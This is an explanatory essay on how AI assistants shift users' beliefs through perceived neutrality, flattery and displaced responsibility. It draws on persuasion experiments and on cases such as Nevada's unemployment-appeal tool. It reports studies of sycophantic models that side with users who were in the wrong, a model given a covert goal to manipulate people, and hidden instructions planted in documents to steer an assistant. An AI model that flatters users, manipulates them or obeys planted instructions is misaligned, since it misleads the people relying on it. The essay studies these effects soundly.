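# How AI assistants shift their operators' beliefs through perceived neutrality and displaced responsibility

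## How an AI assistant comes between a person and the evidence

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, summarises documents and recommends actions in ordinary prose. It is built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. People consult AI assistants about politics, health and purchases, and some now use them for official work. The assistant then stands between a person and evidence they might otherwise have read. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied how this changes what people believe and decide, though they often use the same words for different things.

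When someone in Nevada contests a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from each side and writes a ruling. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has commissioned an AI assistant for these referees. According to *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, the assistant works through the documents and the hearing transcript, picks out the legally relevant points, and produces a summary and a recommendation. The referee keeps full authority over the decision.

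According to the award entry, the assistant also cut decision times by up to 75%, though this figure may not be reliable. In 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and expected to start using it within weeks. During testing, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to use every document in a file. The agency's director said neither problem still occurred. The state's contract with Google, which runs the system, requires nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

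The referee is the *operator*, the person who uses an assistant and acts on, or answers for, the result. Google and the agency are *controllers*, because each can shape what the assistant tells the referee. Anyone who can give the assistant text to read has a little of the same power. An employer who hid instructions to the assistant in a filed document, for example, would be trying to become a controller for that one case. The assistant is an *intermediary*, a system that selects, summarises or argues from evidence that the operator does not see directly.

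Nevada's referees see some of the evidence directly because they sit through the hearing. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reported an estimate that the AI would take two minutes to write a draft and the referee three to five minutes to check it, on the reasoning that a referee who took part in the hearing knows what to look for. The agency later put the check at 10 to 30 minutes. Attending the hearing prepares a referee fairly well to catch errors about the testimony, but less well to catch errors about a thick file of documents that nobody read aloud.

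The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a tool summarises interview transcripts for the British officials who decide asylum claims. Specialists checked every summary before the pilot and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. A legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN notes that such tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas a search index would only point to the existing text.

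Errors in the text an assistant writes can be hard to undo. In Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a Nevada legal-aid lawyer said that a court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the assistant invents a fact and the referee adopts it, the claimant may have no way to get it corrected.

### Selection, framing and argument

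An intermediary can shape belief by what it selects, how it frames it and what it argues. If an assistant leaves a doctor's note out of its summary, every sentence may be true and the reader will still be misled. Framing changes how the reader interprets the facts that are included. For example, "missed three shifts" and "attended all but three shifts in two years" can describe the same worker. Argument is the easiest of the three to notice, because the reader can see which conclusion the reasons support and challenge it, whereas selection and framing can favor a conclusion without stating it.

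Even the order in which people read a summary and its sources matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions of the summaries by reversing the verdicts on the same features. The summaries moved ratings more when participants read them before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence either way.

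When the AI summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But they also rated the reviews as more helpful when the summary had moved them more, so people's accounts of what influenced them are a poor guide to what did.

### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

The referee might come to agree with the assistant through persuasion, manipulation or reliance. *Persuasion* is influence through reasons that a person can inspect and reject, as when the referee reads the assistant's reasons, compares them with the testimony and finds them good. *Manipulation* gets around that inspection, for example by misdescribing a document or playing on the referee's fear of a backlog. *Reliance* is accepting the recommendation without weighing any reasons, so the single word "deny" would have had the same effect.

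Writers disagree about how to use "persuasion" and "manipulation". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates the two much as above. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both and call the honest kind "rational persuasion". Simon's usage is handier for thinking about assistants because it gives honest argument its own name. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that even rational persuasion can end badly if the person lacks access to important information.

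*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, but it leaves them worse off only if it changes their beliefs or actions for the worse. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and, in some conversations, also told it to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or actions changed, so a count of suspicious phrases in a transcript is weak evidence of influence.

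*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that the test of "bypassing rationality" catches both too much and too little. People accept most testimony without conscious deliberation, even when no one is manipulating them, as when a passer-by tells them the time. The test can also miss manipulation that leaves a person's reasoning intact. In the Nevada case, an assistant could show a careful referee true and relevant facts but omit the two documents that point the other way, and the referee would then reason well from a misleading selection of evidence.

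The first half of this objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat reliance as its own category. Relying on an assistant is like accepting testimony, which is often sensible and is as reliable as its source. It becomes overreliance when the output is wrong, and automation bias when the operator follows the machine despite having better evidence available. The second half has the awkward consequence that nobody can rule out manipulation by reading a conversation alone, because the reader may also need to know what the assistant omitted and whether a controller arranged the omission, as happens in hidden steering.

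### How researchers measure a change of mind

In the most common study design, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, use the assistant, and then rate it again. A control group gives both ratings without using the assistant. Ratings can drift for other reasons, such as careless answers or second thoughts, so researchers subtract the control group's change from the first group's. If the first group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's rises from 40 to 42, the effect is 10 points.

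*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. The benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.375 points on the questionnaire, and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.398. Researchers often compare studies that use different scales by dividing each shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The SD here was about 1.5 points, so each shift was roughly a quarter of an SD. If answers follow a bell curve, an upward shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile. Support for policies and intentions to act shifted less, and reliably only after the harm summaries.

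For numerical judgments there is a more direct measure, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 60 units towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the initial estimate is essential because a final answer close to the advice does not by itself show influence. If the advice is 160, a final answer of 155 gives a weight of 0.92 for a person who started at 100 but only 0.17 for one who started at 154.

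The measure produces an extreme number for a trivial revision when the first guess is already close to the advice. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it may mean that everybody moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would mean moving 50%, so by that standard people tend to give their own first guess too much weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave forecasters two AI recommendations at once. The fitted weights in their final forecasts were 0.37 and 0.28 on the AI recommendations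 and 0.35 on their own first forecast. The combined AI weight of 0.65 is close to the two-thirds that an equal three-way split would give.

None of these numbers measures why a person changed their mind, because a referee who tests every reason and then agrees gets the same score as one who clicks "accept" without reading them.

### How far open argument moves people

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which a chatbot openly argues for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 19 language models and 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, agreement with the model's assigned position rose by 9.4 points out of 100 in the average condition, and by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Simon compares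 a shift of about this size to going from mildly opposing beer to being lukewarm about it. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Claims presented as facts accounted for most of the persuasion. Models told to concentrate on information were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point. Models were also less accurate when told to concentrate on information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checks under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. They look more like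 a by-product of making so many claims.

A second set of experiments tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade. AI beat randomly recruited laypeople by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for them. They competed again after about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points.

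Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. AI's advantage seems to come from volume more than from rhetorical skill. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

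Whether participants felt that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants could see the partner's reasons but mostly could not tell which were sound. Some of what these experiments count as persuasion may therefore be closer to reliance on the partner than to people evaluating its reasons.

These experiments also test only open argument, in which the partner takes a side on a stated issue and the participant can answer back. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results cannot show whether a machine's reputation for fairness makes it more persuasive. Simon argues that outside the laboratory the hard part is getting people's attention, which may well be true for political chatbots. An assistant used at work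 already has that attention. The referee has to open the summary to do the job, and nothing on the page suggests that anyone is trying to persuade.

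## Why a machine's advice looks neutral

*Perceived neutrality* is the operator's belief that the assistant has no interest in which answer the operator accepts. A referee who opens an AI summary and senses no attempt to persuade has formed this belief, which may be true or false. The belief is only about motive. An assistant with no stake in the answer can still be wrong, tell the operator nothing new, or give one side more space. In everyday speech, "objective" and "unbiased" can mean disinterested, accurate, informative or balanced, so people can easily go from thinking the assistant is disinterested to thinking it is probably right.

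### Neutrality, accuracy, independence and balance

A source can be accurate without being neutral. An employer's lawyer may never misstate a fact and still want the worker's claim to fail, so the referee can rely on the dates in the lawyer's letter but should wonder which dates the lawyer left out. A source can also be neutral but ignorant, like a stranger at the hearing who has no interest in the outcome and knows nothing about the case. An AI assistant can easily be both neutral and ignorant. Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law during testing, a mistake that can be explained without any motive.

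A source has *independence* if its statement adds evidence beyond what other sources have already supplied. Suppose a city official reads a testing laboratory's press release announcing that a water filter removes lead. The official then asks an assistant whether the filter works, and the assistant finds the same press release and says yes. The assistant has no stake in the filter, and its answer may well be correct, but it gives the official no new evidence. If the official had not seen the press release, the same answer would have been informative. Independence therefore depends on what the operator has already read as well as on the source.

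*Balance* means giving both sides equal space. It is a poor sign of neutrality, though a tempting one because readers can check it by counting. When the evidence favors one side, a neutral source's answer will too, and a partisan with the weaker case may welcome equal space.

Readers can respond well to a chatbot that presents opposing views. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) offered people eight headlines about climate change, four from the mainstream and four opposing it, some of which alleged a secret plot. Participants picked at least four and read summaries from a chatbot called Infobot. The researchers expected people with strong conspiracy beliefs to trust the chatbot less than others did, but found that they trusted it more. Among 177 Americans, the 84 with strong conspiracy beliefs rated their trust at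 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 for the 93 who scored low on such beliefs. A second study found a similar gap between 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change specifically (5.54) and 35 who did not (4.54).

The researchers suggest that conspiracy believers feel shut out of mainstream coverage and welcomed a source that included their side. This is plausible, but the experiments had no one-sided chatbot for comparison, so they did not test it. The instructions in the first study had also told participants that such chatbots "present a balanced selection of news items", so some may have been trusting that description. Age could also explain the first result. Half of the conspiracy believers were between 26 and 40, compared with 17% of the other group, and younger people may like chatbots more. But the difference in trust remained in the second study, where the age gap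 was much smaller.

Conspiracy believers tended to trust the chatbot, but in the first study they spent less time than the other participants on three of the four mainstream articles. Dubey told Dolan (2026), for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, that balance on a question like climate change "is not a neutral act in itself", because scientists do not genuinely dispute it. Somebody chose to give dissenters four of the eight headlines. A reader who assumed that the evidence was split as evenly as the headlines would be badly misinformed, even though the chatbot seemed scrupulously fair.

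### Why people credit machines with neutrality

Infobot gave its users a visible reason to think it fair, but many people seem ready to assume a machine is fair without one. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named this tendency the *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. A small cue can trigger it. On Sundar's account, a reader who learns that a computer picked a news story infers, without much thought, that the choice was free of ideology.

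The idea grew out of an experiment with mixed results that Sundar and Nass published in 2001. Waddell (2025) recounts in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that participants rated news as higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected it, but they did not find it more credible.

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the shortcut where a mistake could cost money. They asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was either a human or a machine. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number, and participants reported being more willing to give it to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who agreed with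 statements expressing the machine heuristic. The type of agent made no difference among people who did not believe in it.

The experiment measured trust that an agent would not misuse a card, which differs slightly from trust that an adviser has no stake in the answer. Both rest on the belief that a machine wants nothing for itself. Human advisers usually show their interests. A salesperson earns commission, a columnist favors a party, and a colleague may want the same promotion. An assistant has no salary or career, so the operator sees no sign of an interest and concludes that there is none. But an assistant that wants nothing can still give slanted advice if whoever controls it has an interest. Sundar made a similar point about the airline experiment, noting that machines may have no ulterior motives, but the people who develop and run them can exploit users' faith in them.

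The heuristic also combines qualities that should be judged separately. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale for measuring it and identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" is close to neutrality, while "expert" is about accuracy. Someone who associates machines with both has no particular reason to ask which of the two qualities a given assistant has.

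Some of the appeal of a machine's advice may come from a low opinion of the alternatives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Adults were the most popular choice at 35%, followed by AI at 28%, and AI did best on factual questions. Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. The paper calls this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people turn to a machine that seems more neutral or competent. The sample is small and the finding is a correlation, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Infobot's popularity with people who distrust the mainstream media.

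Tone probably contributes too. Assistants tend to write like encyclopedias, in level, impersonal prose that includes an objection or two. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that people cannot observe the quality of a machine's advice directly, so they judge it by surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. These cues suggest competence more than neutrality, however, and a controller can easily give them to an assistant whatever it recommends.

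The machine heuristic does not affect every reader or apply in every setting. Waddell showed 820 people news stories credited to either a human or an AI author. Some stories were about data and others about polarising topics, and some participants first received instructions that drew attention to the author. On nine of eleven measures, the credited author made no significant difference. On the other two, readers rated the stories credited to a human as more authentic and more trustworthy. The earlier research Waddell reviews is also mixed. A meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no overall difference in credibility between human and automated news. Liu and Wei found in 2019 that readers thought automated news more objective but less expert, so at least some readers separate neutrality from competence.

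These results are easier to reconcile if some people believe the heuristic strongly and others not at all, as the airline experiment found, because an average over all readers would then show little effect. People may also understand the word "machine" differently than they did in 2001, now that many associate AI with invented facts. An AI label may not make advice look neutral to the typical operator, but it probably does to some operators.

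### Flattery that passes for objectivity

People can also find an assistant objective when it is plainly taking their side. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with users excessively or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

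The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Without telling the participants, they had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who used the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

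Some participants described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 7% of participants who used the flattering AI mentioned objectivity or fairness in their written reflections, compared with 8% for the other AI. Stanford University (2026), announcing the results, reported that people found both types of AI objective at the same rate, and inferred that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. But the underlying figures count only people who raised the subject without being asked, and more than 90% did not.

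Still, neither version of the chatbot in the live experiment was neutral. Each had a verdict before the user typed anything, so anyone who praised either one as impartial was mistaken. If praise for impartiality depended on actual impartiality, neither version should have received much of it.

In another experiment, 801 people read a flattering or critical reply to an imagined quarrel, and the researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written it. This time the researchers also asked how objective the adviser seemed. Flattery had more effect on people who rated the adviser as more objective. This could mean that perceived objectivity makes flattery more persuasive, or that people who found the flattery convincing then rated its source as more objective. Labeling the reply as AI-written did not change the flattery's effect, though participants trusted the supposed human more.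 Testing whether perceived neutrality makes advice more persuasive would require experiments that vary it directly.

Style does not seem to explain much of flattery's effect. In a third experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues wrote the same replies in either a warm, chatty voice or a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how participants judged their own conduct.

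A better explanation may be that people judge neutrality by their own opinions. As Dubey told Dolan, most of us think we formed our opinions objectively and from good information. If I believe I have described a quarrel fairly, an observer who agrees with me seems fair, and one who disagrees seems to have missed something. An assistant that flatters me by agreeing will therefore seem neutral.

### How much neutrality is worth

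A small probability model shows how much believing that an assistant is neutral can shift an operator's beliefs. Suppose an operator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false and asks an assistant about it. The assistant is neutral with probability *n*, and a neutral assistant gives the right answer with probability *a*. An assistant that is not neutral always answers "yes" because its controller wants that answer.

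If the claim is true, a "yes" can come from a neutral assistant that is right, with probability *na*, or from a slanted one, with probability 1 − *n*. If the claim is false, a "yes" can come from a neutral assistant that is wrong, with probability *n*(1 − *a*), or again from a slanted one. Dividing the first total by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a "yes" is when the claim is true than when it is false:

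likelihood ratio = [*na* + (1 − *n*)] / [*n*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *n*)]

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, tells the operator to multiply the initial odds by this ratio. The initial odds here are even, so a ratio of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a belief of 90%. With *a* = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance the assistant is neutral (*n*) | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Belief after a "yes" |
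|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

Perceived neutrality is the operator's estimate of *n*, the chance that the assistant is neutral. An operator who takes neutrality for granted when the real chance is 50% will be 90% sure of something they should be only 63% sure of. This can happen even if the operator judges the assistant's accuracy correctly and applies the rules of probability correctly.

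Better accuracy cannot make up for doubts about neutrality. Even if an assistant were never wrong when neutral, the likelihood ratio of its "yes" could not exceed 1/(1 − *n*). At *n* = 0.9 the limit is 10, which gives a belief of 91%. A "yes" from this assistant, which has a one-in-ten chance of being slanted, is only slightly stronger evidence than a "yes" from one that is certainly neutral but wrong a tenth of the time. As models become more accurate, more of the remaining doubt about a "yes" is about who controls them.

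In this model, by contrast, only a neutral assistant ever answers "no", so the weight of that answer depends on accuracy alone, and belief falls to 10% whether *n* is 0.9 or 0.5. For the same reason, a referee should take notice when the employer's lawyer concedes a point to the worker. This reasoning works only if the operator knows which way the source leans, and with an AI assistant the operator often doesn't know.

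An operator might hope to learn from experience whether an assistant is neutral. Suppose an operator thinks an assistant is 90% likely to be neutral, asks it about five unrelated quarrels, and is told each time that they were in the right. If they thought each quarrel was as likely as not to be their own fault, a neutral assistant would side with them all five times with a probability of 1 in 32, while a flattering one would always do so. Their confidence that the assistant is neutral should therefore fall from 90% to about 22%. But if they believe they are in the right nine times out of ten, and that a neutral assistant judges correctly just as often, they would expect it to agree with them 82% of the time. Their confidence would then fall only to about 77%. The people who are most sure of themselves are therefore the slowest to notice flattery, even if they reason correctly from their initial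 beliefs.

This model simplifies by assuming that the assistant slants either every answer or none. A more careful controller would interfere only with the few answers that matter. The formula still holds if *n* is the chance that this particular answer is free of interference, but then the operator can learn very little about *n* from a long record of fair answers on other subjects.

### Counting one source twice

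The official with the water filter faces a separate problem, counting the same evidence twice, which could happen even if everyone involved were perfectly neutral. Suppose the laboratory is right 90% of the time. An official who starts at even odds should be 90% sure that the filter works after reading the laboratory's press release, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the assistant's answer rests entirely on the press release, the official should stay at 90%. An official who mistakes the answer for a second, independent finding of equal quality will multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, and be 98.8% sure, although the chance of error is still 10%.

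The official often will not know whether the assistant consulted anything besides the laboratory's report. An assistant that only copied the report would repeat its "yes" whether or not the filter works, much as a slanted assistant would. The formula for neutrality therefore applies here too, with *n* now standing for the chance that the second report is independent. If that chance is 50%, the second report multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 9, and the official's belief that the filter works should rise from 90% to about 94%.

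An official who reads two newspaper articles might recognise a laboratory's phrasing in both and realise that they came from one press release. An assistant rewords what it finds, so a repeated claim can easily look like a new one. Asking a second assistant may not help if it reads the same page. The official has to find out where the answer came from to know how much it adds, and the assistant was supposed to save them that work.

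## Does looking neutral make an assistant more persuasive?

In the probability model above, an assistant loses influence as the operator becomes less sure that it is neutral, but real people may not behave this way. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery's effect correlated with perceived objectivity, but a correlation can't show whether looking neutral makes an assistant more persuasive. A better test would be to give everyone the same assistant, change what some of them believe about its motives, and compare how far their opinions move.

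### A warning that the assistant is on the other side

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports such a test with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the amount of affordable housing. Each discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

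The researchers first randomly divided participants into four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. The second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, so people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word. The third group read a partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own side, towards progressive sources for Republicans and conservative ones for Democrats. The fourth group read a stronger partisan warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of the two men together.

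Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 16% to 40%. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34.4% of the control group ended up not agreeing with it at all or siding with the economists, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

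The general warning reduced persuasion by only 0.017 SD, compared with 0.223 SD for the stronger partisan warning, according to the appendix of the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026).

The stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by only 28% compared with no warning. It told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party and showed them its maker's chief executive beside one of that party's best-known politicians. The reduction may have been small partly because some people missed the warning. Between 20% and 24% of participants could not correctly recall afterwards which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. People who missed or disbelieved the warning would lower its average effect, so an assistant probably loses more than 28% of its influence over someone who believes it favours the other party.

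A loss of 28% is also about what mild suspicion should produce. In the model, an undecided operator who is certain that the assistant is neutral goes from 50% to 90% after hearing "yes". If the operator instead thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the assistant is slanted, that 40-point rise shrinks by 28%.

After the stronger partisan warning, participants also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. They did not become noticeably more dismissive, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable. To measure arguing and dismissiveness, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a second language model compare pairs of transcripts, drawn from 2,010 conversations, and judge which participant showed more of each.

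The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people defend the conclusion that suits their side. But a fair-minded person who learns that a source may be slanted also has good reason to question it harder, and the two responses would look much the same in a transcript. The researchers found no sign that the warning worked better on strong partisans or on people who especially disliked the other party. It also worked whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party line. These results make ordinary caution a slightly more plausible explanation, though comparisons between subgroups are imprecise.

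The experiment covered one short conversation about politics with one model. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect accusations of partisan bias to matter less on subjects such as career advice. A referee in Nevada may not care whom Altman has donated to. The equivalent warning for a referee would be that the assistant leans towards denying claims because the agency wants to save money. That warning might have a larger or smaller effect than the one about partisan bias.

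### Changing the label and leaving the motive alone

Other experiments change only whether people think the source is a machine or a person. An AI label mostly makes little difference to how persuasive a message is, though it should make the message more persuasive if people automatically credit machines with neutrality.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had generated the message, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Messages with the AI label were about 1 point less persuasive than messages with the human label, a difference that could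 easily be chance, and they were as persuasive as unlabelled ones. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it.

A loss of 28% would have been about 2.7 points here. The confidence intervals rule out a loss that large between AI-labelled and unlabelled messages, and only just allow one between the AI and human labels. However, both labels contained the word "expert", which may have mattered more to readers than the kind of expert. The researchers had also chosen policies that few people feel strongly about.

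In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it is labelled an "expert". GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory they believed or about some other belief that experts reject. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a significant difference. The word "expert" only implied a person. In that group, 45% clearly described their partner as human afterwards and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

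People are sometimes more persuaded when they think they are talking to a human. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some were told that their partner was a human expert or a layperson. The preprint, *Artificial Influence?*, gives the sample as 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. Believing that the partner was a human expert increased the change in belief, but believing that it was ChatGPT did not. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, as summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI sources had less effect than human ones on what people intended to do, but that the two did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour.

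Perceived neutrality may still have an effect despite these results, because a label changes several beliefs at once. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a message may think the source is less self-interested but also less knowledgeable, and the two effects could cancel out. The label also may not make the source seem more neutral.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that labelling a chatbot as AI can make it seem less neutral and less persuasive. They analysed 554 people in Britain and the United States who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Some debated it with a chatbot labelled as AI, and others with the same chatbot, believing it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers expected the AI label to work better, partly because people would see a machine as more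 neutral. Instead, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human one. Participants also rated the AI 0.7 points less neutral than the supposed human on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points separating the two labels.

This suggests that the AI label reduced perceived neutrality and that perceived neutrality affects persuasion, but the second point is uncertain. Participants rated neutrality after the debate, so those who had changed their minds may have found their partner fairer because they now agreed. The questions were about whether the partner's position came from "an objective analysis of the issue" and whether bias influenced its reasoning, so they covered the quality of the partner's thinking as well as its motives. The researchers also excluded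 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained in that group may have been more trusting in general.

Two German experiments on sunscreen containing nanoparticles also found people sceptical of the chatbot. In one, 1,059 people read the same text, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7 for trustworthiness). In the other, 508 people read the chatbot's answers, some of them after a disclaimer that its sources were unknown and might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or the credibility of the information, and it barely changed how objective the chatbot seemed. More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's sources, but the results were much the same among those who passed. Both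 experiments measured only what people thought of the source and its information, so they cannot show whether anyone's opinion of sunscreen changed.

AI labels do make some kinds of content less persuasive. In two experiments on AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A photograph persuades people because it seems to record an event, so learning that AI made it removes most of the evidence. But learning who wrote an argument about paying student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

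### Arguing with something that cannot change its mind

An AI label can make an assistant more persuasive for a reason unrelated to neutrality, which is that people argue back less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

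Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. They saw little point in trying to persuade it, so they came up with fewer of the objections that would have helped them keep their own view.

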